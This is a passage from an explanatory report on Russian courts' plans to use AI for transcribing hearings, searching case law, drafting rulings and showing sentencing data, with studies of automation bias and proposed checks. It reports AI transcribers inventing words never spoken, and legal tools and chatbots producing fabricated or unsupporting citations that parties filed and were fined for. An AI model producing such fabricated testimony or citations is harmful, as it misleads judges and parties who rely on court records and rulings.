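| Word error rate | 2% | 8% |
| Errors that change the testimony | "I did not sign the receipt" loses its "not"; "fifteen thousand roubles" becomes "fifty thousand" | None: the errors are lost hesitations, repetitions and wrong word endings |

A court would be much safer with the transcript from Program B, even though Program A scores four times better, because A's transcript leaves out a "not". That omission adds only 0.1 percentage points to A's error rate. The Russian word is *ne*, a short syllable that speakers often barely pronounce.

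A low error rate can still mean many errors. An hour of steady speech at 120 words a minute contains 7,200 words, so an error rate of 2 per cent leaves 144 errors. Most will be trivial, but the secretary does not know in advance which ones matter.

The standard calculation also ignores who said what. If the software got every word right but swapped the speaker labels for the witness and the lawyer, its word error rate would be zero. Testers usually disregard punctuation too. A court should therefore separately count mistakes in negations, names, sums, dates and speakers, and report how many records contain at least one error that changes the meaning. Word error rate is useful for comparing two versions of the same software, but a poor basis for deciding whether a court can rely on a record.

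### Invented passages and difficult speech

Some speech recognisers produce text much as a language model does, by predicting what comes next. When the audio contains little information, they may keep predicting and write words that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, documented this in OpenAI's Whisper system. Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent of the audio segments tested, and was more likely to do so for speakers with long pauses.

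That result concerns an older system and does not predict how often UNICA-AI will transcribe words nobody said. Developers can reduce such errors by using a separate program to remove silence before recognition begins. But courtrooms have plenty of pauses, for instance while a judge looks for a page, so the risk is worth testing. A simple test would be to play the system an hour of rustling paper, coughing and silence, since any words in the transcript would be invented.

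Speech recognition needs to be tested separately on different accents. The second stage of the pilot added Dagestan, Chuvashia and Udmurtia, where many people have a first language other than Russian. A recogniser trained mainly on standard Russian may work well in St Petersburg and noticeably worse in Makhachkala, Dagestan's capital. An average for all 21 regions could hide the difference, so the courts would need to measure accuracy in each region, separately for native and non-native speakers.

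Парламентская газета reports that the AI Concept also provides for software to translate speech in real time. If the record contained only the Russian translation, a reader could not tell that an answer had been mistranslated. To catch such errors, the court would have to keep the audio of the witness's original words and let someone who speaks the language check the translation against it.

When two people talk at once into one microphone, the software often transcribes only one of them or mixes their words together. Separate microphones help, and so does a judge who tells people to take turns. Objections and heated exchanges are often the passages that parties later dispute, so testers should include them in the sample as well as clear recordings.

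### Checks on the finished record

The most important safeguard is to keep the audio, at least until all appeals are over. Хомякова writes that higher courts usually give priority to the recording when it conflicts with the written record, although their practice is not uniform. A bill that she describes as a compromise would make the audio a formal part of the record in criminal cases. Software can make the recording much easier to use by linking each sentence of the written record to the moment it was spoken, so a judge can click on a disputed answer and hear it.

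Courts should also keep the software's first draft. Kunev has promised that the system will log every user interaction, according to РАПСИ. If the log includes edits, the court can compare drafts with signed records and see what secretaries correct most often. The number of corrections would be a minimum estimate of errors, since it leaves out those nobody noticed.

Speech recognition software can usually calculate how probable each word is, and the draft can highlight the doubtful ones for the secretary to replay. But the software can also be wrong about words it rated as highly probable, so it would make sense to highlight every sum, date, name and negation in testimony too, whatever their probability. A second person could check the rest by listening to randomly chosen passages. This sampling matters more as courts prepare more records this way, because one fault in the software could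 affect thousands of cases.

The parties are well placed to catch what the secretary misses, because they know what they said. They need both the text and the audio to do so within three days, especially after a long trial. At present they may see the record only after the verdict. In a case from Smolensk Region, defence lawyers complained on appeal that the judge had no finished record when deciding the case, and one argued that the verdict simply repeated the indictment as a result. The appeal court replied that the law does not require a record at that stage. Хомякова thinks that AI transcription might allow parliament to change the law so that the parties could read the record and object to errors, such as a missing "not" in a witness's testimony, before the judge retires to decide.

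## Finding case law and drafting court documents

Under the AI Concept, AI would help judges find the applicable law and write a ruling after a hearing. At Kazan Digital Week, Kunev described a planned decision-support system that would supply legislation, the Supreme Court's explanations and rulings in similar cases, according to РАПСИ. In criminal cases, it would also show the range of usual sentences, for reference only. The Concept also provides for AI to draft whole rulings or single passages and to check their logic and technical accuracy.

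### How a program answers from past rulings

Kunev warned that a language model is not a search engine and makes up an answer when it doesn't find one. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from the results.

Engineers first build an index. They collect laws, rulings and official explanations, cut them into passages of a few paragraphs, and label each passage with its court, number, date and legal status. They have to cut carefully because rulings usually set out each party's arguments before the court's own view, and a passage from the wrong part may contain an argument that the court went on to reject.

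Another program then turns each passage into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a judge types a question, the program converts it in the same way and measures how close it is to every passage. With lists of only two numbers, the calculation looks like this:

similarity = (q₁ × p₁ + q₂ × p₂) ÷ (length of q × length of p)

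Suppose the question is whether a debtor's letter restarts the limitation period, and its numbers are (0.8, 0.6). A passage about acknowledging debts has the numbers (0.6, 0.8), and one about late deliveries has (0.96, −0.28). All three lists have length 1, so the debt passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and ranks above the delivery passage, which scores 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60.

The score measures whether two texts share a subject, and such texts may still contradict each other. "The letter acknowledges the debt" and "the letter does not acknowledge the debt", for example, would get very similar numbers. Most systems also run an ordinary keyword search to find article and ruling numbers, which carry little meaning for the first method to use.

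The two searches might return a hundred passages. A slower model then processes each passage together with the question and re-sorts them. Only the top five or ten go to the language model, so a decisive passage in eleventh place is left out. A good system also considers the court's rank and the document's date when sorting, so that a current explanation by the Supreme Court's Plenum comes before an old district court ruling.

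The language model receives the question, the chosen passages and an instruction to answer only from them, with a citation after each statement. It should reply that it found nothing if the passages contain no answer, but models do not always follow these instructions. A final check therefore looks up every cited document and compares each statement with the passage it cites. The labels from *When Citations Mislead?* (supported, refuted, not found) would suit this comparison.

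Reports on the AI Concept do not show that it prescribes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), although CNews lists "RAG" among the keywords of its article on the Concept. Kunev's remarks are better evidence for the method's use. He said that the system would work from official sources, namely verified Supreme Court decisions that have taken legal effect, and that checks must cover whether a cited document exists, whether the AI reports it accurately, and whether it answers the question. RAG is the obvious way to meet these conditions, since a model trained only on rulings cannot reliably show where a sentence came from.

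The scope of the search is less clear. Kunev named Supreme Court decisions as the official sources, but he also promised rulings in similar cases. Few disputes over utility bills reach the Supreme Court, so a magistrate who searched only its decisions would often find a general rule but no similar case. A wider collection would include lower-court rulings of uneven quality.

### Routine orders and contested rulings

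"Drafting" covers two very different jobs, one of which is filling in a standard text. A court payment order for an unpaid utility bill, for example, contains the names of the creditor and the debtor, the sum, the period of the debt, the fee and the legal basis. It needs no discussion of the evidence. A program can copy these details from the application, and a mistake usually comes from a wrong entry in one field. The procedure also has a safeguard, because the magistrate has to cancel the order if the debtor objects in time. The document builder that Moscow's magistrates have used since 2021 probably works this way.

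In a contested case, Russia's civil procedure code requires the court to state which facts it found, on what evidence, and why it accepted or rejected the parties' arguments. A template cannot supply this reasoning. A language model can, but the reasoning depends on which side should win. If the judge has already decided, the model will produce persuasive reasons for that decision, though it could usually have done the same for the other side. Asking for a draft before deciding leaves the choice of winner to the model. Official accounts of the AI Concept do not specify whether the judge must decide before the model writes.

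In *Технологии искусственного интеллекта в уголовном судопроизводстве*, the legal scholar Ткачева (2026) would let judges in criminal trials use AI to find law and case law, check documents, detect contradictions in the evidence and prepare draft decisions. They should not use it to analyse evidence, classify the offence or set the punishment. These two lists conflict, because drafting a complete verdict involves all three prohibited tasks. Her proposal makes sense if AI drafts only the parts that decide nothing, such as the history of the proceedings, or writes up conclusions the judge has already reached.

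Москва 24's *"Коммерсантъ": более 95% судей в России будут использовать ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that neural networks could produce 30–50 per cent of draft procedural documents. A magistrate's court might reach that target with payment orders and summonses alone, without using AI to write the reasons for any ruling.

### Checks on the judge's own text

Some of the planned checks would apply to a ruling no matter who wrote it. Technical errors are the easiest to check for. For example, the court might calculate a debt of 58,000 roubles in its reasons but award 85,000 in the final paragraph, or the defendant's surname might change halfway through. A program can catch the first error with simple rules if it has identified the two figures that should match, and a language model can help identify them.

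Checking logic is harder. A current model can detect an obvious contradiction, such as a judge accepting that a claim is out of time and then granting it in full. Weak inferences are more difficult because the text may still be consistent. If a judge concludes from one late payment that a tenant acted in bad faith, deciding whether that conclusion follows requires legal judgement. An alert for the judge to review such a passage could be useful, but an automatic rewrite could change the ruling.

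To compare a draft with Supreme Court positions, the program would use the same kind of search as before. For each paragraph, it would look for positions on the same question and flag those that seem to conflict with the draft. The pilot already allows this check, according to Krasnov's remarks in Российская газета, and it could address his complaint about rulings that contradict the Supreme Court. But a legal position usually rests on particular facts, and a judge may have a good reason not to follow it where the facts differ. A program that compares mainly the wording will flag that judge's ruling too, and will miss a bad ruling that quotes the right position but misapplies it.

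Krasnov also thinks AI could detect when regions apply the same rule differently in similar circumstances, and Kunev wants it to group the reasons higher courts overturn rulings. In both uses, AI would examine many cases at once to help the Supreme Court decide where to issue explanations.

Kunev's rule for drafts is that the judge must check the substance, every fact must have support in the case file, and every legal reference must be genuine and applicable. Krasnov similarly said, according to Vesti, that when AI offers a legal position with citations, the judge has to look for errors and independently assess whether it is sound.

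### Where search and drafting go wrong

A program without AI can detect an invented ruling by comparing its number, date and court with a database. This works best for the commercial courts, which publish nearly all their rulings online. The courts of general jurisdiction withhold some categories of case and remove personal details from others, so a ruling attributed to them that is missing from the database may be either invented or unpublished.

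A real ruling that does not support the point is more dangerous than an invented one, because checking that the ruling exists will not reveal the error. The cited passage may record a party's argument instead of the court's conclusion. The ruling may have depended on a contract clause that is missing from the present case, or a higher court may have later overturned it. Kunev's restriction to decisions in legal effect guards against part of this, if somebody updates the database promptly.

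A draft modelled on old court orders may not reflect current law. One based on tax-debt orders from 2024, for example, might omit the out-of-court procedure that has applied since November 2025. But the index still needs repealed law, because a dispute over a 2019 contract may depend on the rules in force that year. The index therefore has to keep each version of a law with its start and end dates, and the search has to take into account when the events took place. If the software misreads that date in a scanned contract, it may retrieve the wrong version of the relevant article.

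Kunev's rule does not catch a draft decision that leaves out an argument. Suppose a defendant makes four arguments and the draft answers only three. Every fact has support in the file and every reference is genuine, but the missing argument might have won the case. If the program wrote the draft from an AI summary that had already left out the argument, comparing the draft with the summary would not reveal the omission. A better check is to list the arguments in the parties' original submissions and link each one to the paragraph that answers it, which would show any the draft had missed.

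A tool that drafts from the parties' submissions may also copy a false citation from one of them into the ruling. Tracing the citation to the case file would only confirm that a party had used it, so the lookup has to cover the parties' citations as well as those the model adds.

### Tests of legal research tools

The best-known study of such systems, *Hallucination-Free?* by Varun Magesh and colleagues, appeared in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in 2025. It tested three commercial products for American lawyers that search legal databases before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, a general language model without access to those databases.

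The researchers fixed their 202 questions and their method before collecting the results. Some questions were ordinary legal research, some depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, some asked for simple facts about a case, and some contained a false premise, such as asking why a judge had dissented from a ruling she had joined. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or the facts, or if it cited a source that did not support the statement. The second criterion makes the study especially relevant to court drafts, because looking up a citation in a database only confirms that the source exists.

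Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 per cent. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42 per cent and hallucinated on 33 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17 per cent, but gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent. GPT-4, which did not search real documents, hallucinated on 43 per cent. Searching therefore helped a good deal, but all three legal products still hallucinated, although suppliers had advertised that their tools would avoid or even eliminate hallucinations.

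These figures need adjusting before anyone applies them to Russia. The researchers deliberately included difficult and misleading questions, so ordinary work would probably have produced fewer errors. They also ran the tests in 2024, and models have improved greatly since. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI compared three newer legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 American legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall and the lawyers 69 per cent. Human research contains errors too, so it would be unfair to hold a court's software to a standard of perfection that judges don't meet themselves.

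The 2026 test *When Citations Mislead?* is a better model for a Russian test than a quiz with short answers. A court could take real Supreme Court decisions, write accurate and subtly inaccurate statements about each, and count how many of the inaccurate ones the checking program misses. The statements would have to be in Russian and cover amended laws, since a good result on American court opinions does not show that a Russian model can identify which version of a code applies.

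Even low error rates add up over a document. If a program gets each citation right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, about 46 per cent of drafts with twelve citations would contain at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.95¹²). At 99 per cent accuracy, about 11 per cent would. Because a judge signs whole rulings, a supplier's error rate per answer is of limited use to them.

### Invented citations in Russian courts

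Russian courts have already received filings that cite false case law generated by AI. In August 2026 the Intellectual Property Court fined an entrepreneur from Votkinsk, a town in Udmurtia, 5,000 roubles (about $65), according to the business news agency Прайм's *Суд оштрафовал бизнесмена за фейковую судебную практику, сгенерированную ИИ* (2026). His cassation appeal contained 12 references to case law. Some of them, including one to a supposed Supreme Court position, cited rulings that did not exist or did not contain the conclusions he attributed to them. The court was not persuaded by his representative, who argued that mistakes caused by AI services showed no disrespect for the court, that the inexact quotations were a technical error and that the false references were isolated.

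In September the Supreme Court advised lawyers to check documents after using AI. Ведомости reports that the advice followed a case in which a party's representative had relied on an AI-generated court explanation.

Fines on companies have been higher. The commercial court of Vologda Region, one of the pilot regions, fined StroyAktiv 30,000 roubles in a claim for damages, Российская газета reported on 5 October. StroyAktiv had cited rulings by a higher commercial court in four cases, and the judge found none of them in the official case database. The company admitted that the case law had nothing to do with its claim and said it had copied the references from the internet, but could not name the source. The newspaper blames a neural network, although StroyAktiv's explanation does not make clear whether the company used one itself or copied references that somebody else had invented.

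The same article mentions an earlier fine of 50,000 roubles on a company called TsSS. In December, Прайм reported that the commercial court of the West Siberian District had imposed a fine of the same size over a company's cassation appeal that cited untraceable rulings and invented quotations. The two reports may concern the same case. The entrepreneur's fine was only 5,000 roubles, probably more because the commercial procedure code has long set a much lower maximum for individuals than for organisations than because the conduct was less serious.

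In the Vologda, West Siberian and Votkinsk cases, the courts treated the false references as disrespect for the court. The Vologda court stressed that parties may not *deliberately* cite explanations that do not exist. A party who trusts a chatbot's false citation is not deliberately deceiving the court, but the Intellectual Property Court rejected the excuse of technical error. In practice, a party who fails to check a citation now risks a fine even if they did not mean to mislead the court.

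The reported fines are small and few. In July, Коммерсантъ put the worldwide total of fines for such errors at more than $1.6 million and counted up to 827 cases a year. The number of false citations that Russian courts have missed is unknown. Courts are most likely to catch them in commercial cases, where the judge or the opposing party can search the public database within minutes.

The Russian fines described here all concern filings. An invented citation in a ruling would be more serious, because it would carry the court's authority until a higher court corrected it. *Зраджена довіра*, in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес (2026), reports that in July 2026 India's Supreme Court overturned a lower court's ruling that relied on six fake precedents. Russia may soon have its own data. *The Supreme Court will compile a summary of case law*, a note by the Russian law firm KKMP, reports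 that Krasnov has ordered a review of disputes involving AI, including appeals arguing that a judge used AI to reach a decision.

### One citation, from claim to source

An invented case with a real citation shows what a proper check involves. In March 2026, a supplier sues a customer for a debt that fell due on 1 February 2022. The general limitation period of three years ended on 1 February 2025, so the customer asks the court to reject the claim as out of time. An AI tool drafts a judgment for the supplier that includes this sentence: "The defendant's letter of 10 June 2024 interrupted the limitation period (Resolution of the Supreme Court's Plenum No. 43 of 29 September 2015, point 20)."

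The sentence decides the case. If a debtor acknowledges a debt within the limitation period, the three years start again, and the supplier would have until June 2027. The check runs as follows:

| Question | How to answer it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the resolution exist? | Look up the number and date | Yes |
| Is this the current text? | Compare the database's version with the official one, since the Plenum has amended the resolution | Yes, if the database is up to date |
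| Does point 20 deal with this question? | Read the point | Yes, it covers acts by which a debtor acknowledges a debt |
| Does it support the sentence? | Compare the two | Only if the letter acknowledged the debt; a reply to a demand does not do so by itself |
| What did the customer write? | Open the letter in the case file | "We have received your demand and are checking the delivery documents" |

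The resolution is genuine and on the right subject, but the draft's conclusion is wrong. A program could answer the first two questions reliably. A language model could probably answer the next two, although it might overlook the exception for simple replies. The last question requires someone to read the letter and the judge to decide what it means.

The judge cannot yet dismiss the claim either. Point 20 also mentions a signed statement of mutual accounts and a request to postpone payment as possible acknowledgements, so the judge should look for one from before February 2025. If checking one citation this way takes three minutes, checking a ruling with a dozen takes 36, more than a magistrate has on average for an entire case.

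## Keeping the decision with the judge

On 1 December Krasnov told the chairmen of regional courts that the judge always has the final word, РИА Новости reports. Kunev was more specific, saying that only a judge decides a case, which means assessing its circumstances, applying the law and bearing full responsibility for the ruling. He added that this principle allows no broader interpretation, according to РАПСИ.

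If a judge signed a ruling that software wrote and nobody read, the decision would still formally be the judge's. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the Vologda Regional Court already uses AI to draft judicial decisions. Some judges, mostly in Moscow, have used it for court orders, summonses and sentencing templates for standard offences such as theft.

### What the law reserves to judges

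The constitution provides the strongest protection. Article 118 allows only courts to administer justice, and Article 120 makes judges independent and subject only to the constitution and federal law. Under Article 119, a judge must be a Russian citizen aged at least 25 with a law degree and five years' legal experience. Replacing judges with software would therefore require a constitutional amendment.

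Under Article 17 of Russia's criminal procedure code, judges assess evidence by their "inner conviction", guided by the law and their conscience, and no evidence has a weight fixed in advance. The codes for civil and commercial cases contain similar rules. A program's credibility score would break these rules if judges had to accept it, but probably not if they could ignore it.

Article 303 of the criminal procedure code requires one of the judges who decided the case to write the verdict by hand or produce it "with technical means", and requires all of them to sign it. The code dates from 2001, so its drafters presumably had word processors in mind. Lawyers can argue about whether a judge who edits a language model's text has produced the verdict.

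The framework AI law, No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026, adds little. Most of it took effect on 1 September, and some provisions follow on 1 March 2027. It mainly supports the development of large Russian models. The Oxford Institute reports that the law has no specific rules for criminal proceedings, and the institute mentions none for other court cases. The law's provisions on labelling AI content cover sound and images, so they would not apply to the text of a ruling.

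The AI Concept states the promise, but it is a plan that the Supreme Court's chairman approved by order, and presumably a chairman could change it the same way. A party who showed that a judge had ignored it would probably still have to prove a breach of the procedural code. Russia's code of judicial ethics does not mention AI, while Ukraine's allows judges to use AI only if its use does not concern assessing evidence or making decisions, as the Ukrainian Supreme Court judge Ян Берназюк (2026) explains in *Штучний інтелект у правосудді*.

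"Full responsibility" also has limits. Russian judges can face prosecution for a knowingly unjust ruling, but a judge who overlooks a false citation in a draft has not acted knowingly. The usual consequence would be reversal by a higher court, though the judge could also face disciplinary proceedings if the carelessness was gross.

### Telling the parties, and challenging the use of AI

In May 2026 the Supreme Court's Plenum instructed parties in civil cases to tell the court when they submit evidence obtained with AI. The Oxford Institute records no similar requirement for the court to tell the parties when a judge has used AI. A party may therefore lose a case without learning that AI wrote part of the ruling.

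Parties can raise suspected AI use on appeal, but two such challenges failed in 2026. Two police officers convicted of bribery argued that AI had generated parts of the judgment, relying on a linguistic report which suggested that text had been inserted mechanically without real judicial reasoning. In March the Fourth Cassation Court found no evidence of "robotised justice". It added that the law does not bar technical tools in drafting, provided the court itself makes the decision. The other challenge came from a woman who had missed a deadline in a dispute with Russian Post and pointed to a typing error as a sign of AI. In April the Second Cassation Court held that the error had no bearing on the deadline.

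The Oxford Institute concludes that Russian courts have "consistently upheld" AI help with drafting. These two cases only weakly support that conclusion, because the court did not establish in either case that a judge had used AI. The March ruling's test is whether the court itself made the decision, but a defendant has almost no way to show that it did not. Stylistic analysis is weak evidence because judges have always copied standard passages. Kunev has promised a log of every interaction with the system, which would be much better evidence, but he did not say whether the parties could see it.

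Opening the whole log might reveal which doubts the judge had before deciding. In criminal trials judges deliberate in secret, and a breach of that secrecy is enough to overturn the verdict. A ruling could instead state which tool the court used and for what, for example that software drafted the history of the proceedings. The parties would then know which passages to check, and the judge's deliberations would stay secret.

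The Supreme Court's review of AI disputes may settle some of this. The review, which the court announced on 27 May, is meant to give lower courts unified guidance and is the first to cover the whole country and all types of proceedings, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026).

### How people respond to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) adopted an AI charter in January that lists automation bias among the especially important risks. The Court warns that this bias could lower the quality of rulings and make case law stagnate.

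Studies of real judges have mostly concerned risk scores, which are much simpler than a drafted ruling. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether the judge would see a bail recommendation and a score predicting how likely an arrested person was to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023, from 1,891 cases, that showing the judge the score and recommendation had little overall effect on decisions. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make bail decisions significantly more accurate, and that the algorithm alone often did worse than the judge.

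Judges in Virginia gave more weight to risk scores when sentencing. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that defendants with high scores received longer sentences than before the scores were introduced, and those with low scores received shorter ones, although judges were free to disregard the score and often did, particularly for young defendants. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

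A language model gives reasons as well as a number, and fluent reasons may be harder to resist than a number alone. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout. For the others, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85 per cent among doctors who received only sound advice and 73 per cent among the others. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

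Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

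People also make too little use of good advice from AI. Ethan Goh and colleagues tested 50 American doctors in 2024 and found that those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for those without it. The model on its own scored far higher than either group. AI can help more with legal work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic legal tasks. AI tools made the students considerably faster on most tasks and often improved the quality of their work. Students using a tool that searched legal sources produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI, while those using a reasoning model without such a search produced more.

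In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues had volunteers judge defendants in a simulated process and showed them a supposed AI system's opinion either before or after they gave their own. Wrong AI opinions reduced accuracy more when volunteers saw them first. Although the volunteers were not judges, this may be the most useful finding for courts, and judges could easily note their provisional conclusion before the software shows them a draft.

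None of these experiments tested an overloaded Russian magistrate reviewing a complete draft ruling. Their results suggest that judges are unlikely to accept everything in a draft, but just as unlikely to reliably catch well-written mistakes before signing.

### Twenty minutes a case

A magistrate has an average of twenty minutes for each case, including the hearing, but some cases take much longer than others. Suppose that 400 of the 490 cases in a month of 168 working hours are payment orders and similar paperwork taking eight minutes each (an invented mix). They would take 53 hours, leaving 76 minutes for each of the other 90 cases. After a half-hour hearing, the magistrate would have 46 minutes to study the file, decide and write the ruling. Checking a dozen citations would take 36 of those minutes.

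Supporters of the AI Concept start from this shortage of time. Elena Galyashina, a department head at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, told Vesti that the Concept's most important aim is to rid the courts of routine work, from filing to enforcement. She thinks it meets the likely objections because the judge keeps the key role, the AI only assists, and the system has to be transparent and record every interaction. Krasnov argues that a judge freed from technical routine has more time to examine the evidence and understand the case, according to Российская газета. Moscow advocate Shon Betrozov, also on Vesti, said that judges are human and can forget a legal rule, which AI could remind them of.

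Their case is stronger because overloaded judges already take shortcuts. A judge with no time to write may copy from an old ruling or from the prosecution's papers. An AI draft that links every fact to a page in the case file would be easier to check than copied text. If AI saved a quarter of the magistrate's time, it would free 42 hours a month.

Sceptics reply that nothing reserves those 42 hours for evidence. At the new speed, a court could instead give the same magistrate about 160 more cases a month. Krasnov himself has complained about judges who rubber-stamp extensions of detention, which shows that many judges under pressure approve a text somebody else has prepared without scrutinising it. A polished draft with citations would be even easier to sign. In November the news site RuNews24 (2026) warned in *ИИ подскажет, судья решит* that the judge's "last word" might become an empty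 formality.

Some Russian scholars object on principle to AI deciding cases. Burdina and Kornev (2024), in *Technologies Versus Justice*, argue that a just decision requires understanding of the law and the facts, which a computer only simulates. They also fear that putting a machine between people in court will debase the judge. Tumanov (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Human Judges?*, defends the classical principles of a fair hearing against Russian colleagues who expect AI to replace judges sooner or later. Philosophers dispute whether computers can understand anything, but the practical worry that judges will sign rulings without reading them does not depend on the answer. A judge who does so has not applied the understanding that Burdina and Kornev say a just decision requires.

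Viktor Momotov, then chairman of the Council of Judges, made a more useful distinction in 2023. Burdina and Kornev report that he thought AI could handle undisputed debt claims because deciding them is "largely technical". The supporters' argument is convincing for such claims, as long as somebody has checked that they are undisputed. In contested cases, the sceptics seem closer to being right unless courts protect the time AI saves, for instance by capping the number of cases per judge.

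The authorities are also trying to reduce the courts' workload without AI. In June the Supreme Court proposed letting courts decide larger claims by payment order, where the limit is now 500,000 roubles, and by simplified procedure. Российская газета reports that the court expects this to leave more time for complex disputes. The claims moved to these procedures would get less scrutiny. Moscow is to have 500 magistrates instead of 471, according to Парламентская газета. If their workload matches the national average, the increase would give them a little over a minute more for each case.

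### Reference data on punishments

The planned tool closest to the judge's decision would show the usual sentences in similar criminal cases. Kunev described this material as only an opinion on the permissible limits of punishment, not an instruction. He said judges may use it only if they individually assess the circumstances and the offender's personality, because how common a punishment is "in no way" justifies imposing it on a particular person, РАПСИ reports.

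He is right, and Article 60 of the criminal code supports him. It requires the court to consider the seriousness of the crime, the offender's personality, mitigating and aggravating circumstances, and the effect of the punishment on the offender's reform and family. A table of past sentences shows how other judges sentenced other people, but not whether those judges were right or whether this defendant resembles those people.

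Much depends on which cases the program treats as similar. In an invented example, 200 people have been convicted of the same kind of theft:

| Group | People | Average sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First offence, goods returned | 80 | 4 months |
| First offence, goods not returned | 70 | 10 months |
| Repeat offence | 50 | 22 months |
| All | 200 | 10.6 months |

A six-month sentence for a first offender who returned the goods would look lenient if the screen showed only the overall average, but harsh if it showed similar cases. The program might choose the wrong cases because past rulings mention the return of goods in different words, or not at all. Judges would need to see how the program selected the cases and be able to open them.

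Even an irrelevant number can influence a criminal sentence. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine gave an average of 7.8 months and those who rolled three gave 5.3, although they knew that the dice had nothing to do with the case. The study was small, but judges have much better reasons to consider real sentencing data than a dice roll, so that data is likely to influence them more.

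Some pull towards the average may be desirable. If two courts punish the same conduct very differently, one of the defendants has probably received an unjust sentence, and comparison with other cases may be the only way to notice. But if sentences were too harsh from the start, the pull may also keep them that way. Suppose the sentences judges favour in a case range from 6 to 18 months, with an average of 12, and each judge moves a third of the way towards that average. The sentences will then range from 8 to 16 months, but the average will still be 12, even if the right sentence is 8. Later judges will see the narrower range, and a sentence of 6 months will look more unusual than before.

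Two rules would help keep the sentencing decision with the judge. The program should show the data only after the judge has found the defendant guilty and noted a provisional sentence. The defence and the prosecution should see the same figures, so they can argue why the case differs.

### Teaching judges to disagree

Krasnov says that the judge of the future must have the professional ability to disagree with AI and give reasons. Коммерсантъ reports that judges in classes at the Lebedev State University of Justice look for errors in legal positions suggested by AI. They also work on cases with videos created or altered with AI, deciding what needs checking and which questions to put to experts. Krasnov would like specialised programmes for different types of proceedings.

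The training seems to be new, since the Oxford Institute found no compulsory AI training for Russian judges as of July. It has support among lawyers, including Ivan Solovyov, who told RT that the technology would help relieve the overloaded courts. Коммерсантъ's report does not mention how long the classes last or whether judges must pass a test.

Looking for errors in real examples is a better exercise than a lecture on the risks of AI. But a judge in such a class knows that the text probably contains a mistake. At work, perhaps 19 drafts in 20 will be sound, and after several good ones the judge will expect the next to be good too. The Pakistani trial shows that trained professionals can still follow wrong advice, but it had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the training helped. The classes would be more realistic if most of the examples were correct and judges did not know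 how many were wrong.

Krasnov's demand for reasons could also encourage judges to accept the software's suggestions. If judges have to explain why they reject a suggestion but can accept one with a click, accepting will be quicker. It may also be safer if the suggestion quotes the Supreme Court and a higher court is likely to review the case. The software could prompt judges for one sentence of explanation whether they accept or reject the suggestion, at least on the point that decides the case.

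### What real review would look like

If the system logs every interaction, the courts will have a good deal of evidence about how judges use it. Each sign has an innocent or misleading explanation, so it would take several together to show that judges review drafts properly:

| Sign | What would suggest real review | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a draft to signing | Enough to read it and check the main points | An open document may sit unread |
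| Sources opened | The judge looked at the evidence behind the decisive facts | The judge may have read the paper file instead |
| Changes | Some affect the reasons or the result | A good draft needs few |
| Order of work | The judge noted a conclusion before seeing the draft | The note may be a formality |
| Planted errors | Judges find most of them | Judges who expect a test look harder |

The time a judge spends on a draft is most useful for proving that the judge did not review it. A 2,000-word ruling takes about ten minutes to read at 200 words a minute, so a judge who signs it after 40 seconds has not read it. The AI Concept treats a high share of drafts accepted without major changes as a goal, but a high share doesn't prove whether judges reviewed the drafts.

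Planted errors give more direct evidence, and courts can use closed cases to avoid any risk to real parties. A single judge's result would mean little, because a judge who finds 12 of 20 errors, or 60 per cent, could plausibly have a true detection rate from 36 to 81 per cent. The courts should combine the results of many judges, which would also fit Kunev's assurance that the courts will use AI analytics to study trends and not to rate a judge by a single indicator.

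The most revealing test would use two drafts of the same ruling. A hundred judges receive the file of a closed case that could have gone either way. Fifty of them, chosen at random, get a draft that finds for the claimant, and the other fifty get one that finds for the defendant. If the judges decide independently of the draft, roughly the same share of each group will find for the claimant. If 40 of the first fifty do so and only 20 of the second, the draft has changed the outcome for about two judges in five. The university could run this test in its training classes within a few weeks.

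## Who controls the system and its data

The log of a judge's work with AI could protect the parties or expose the judge, depending on who can open it. The courts have to decide who has access, and settle other questions of control, as they move their software onto a single platform.

### One platform for all courts

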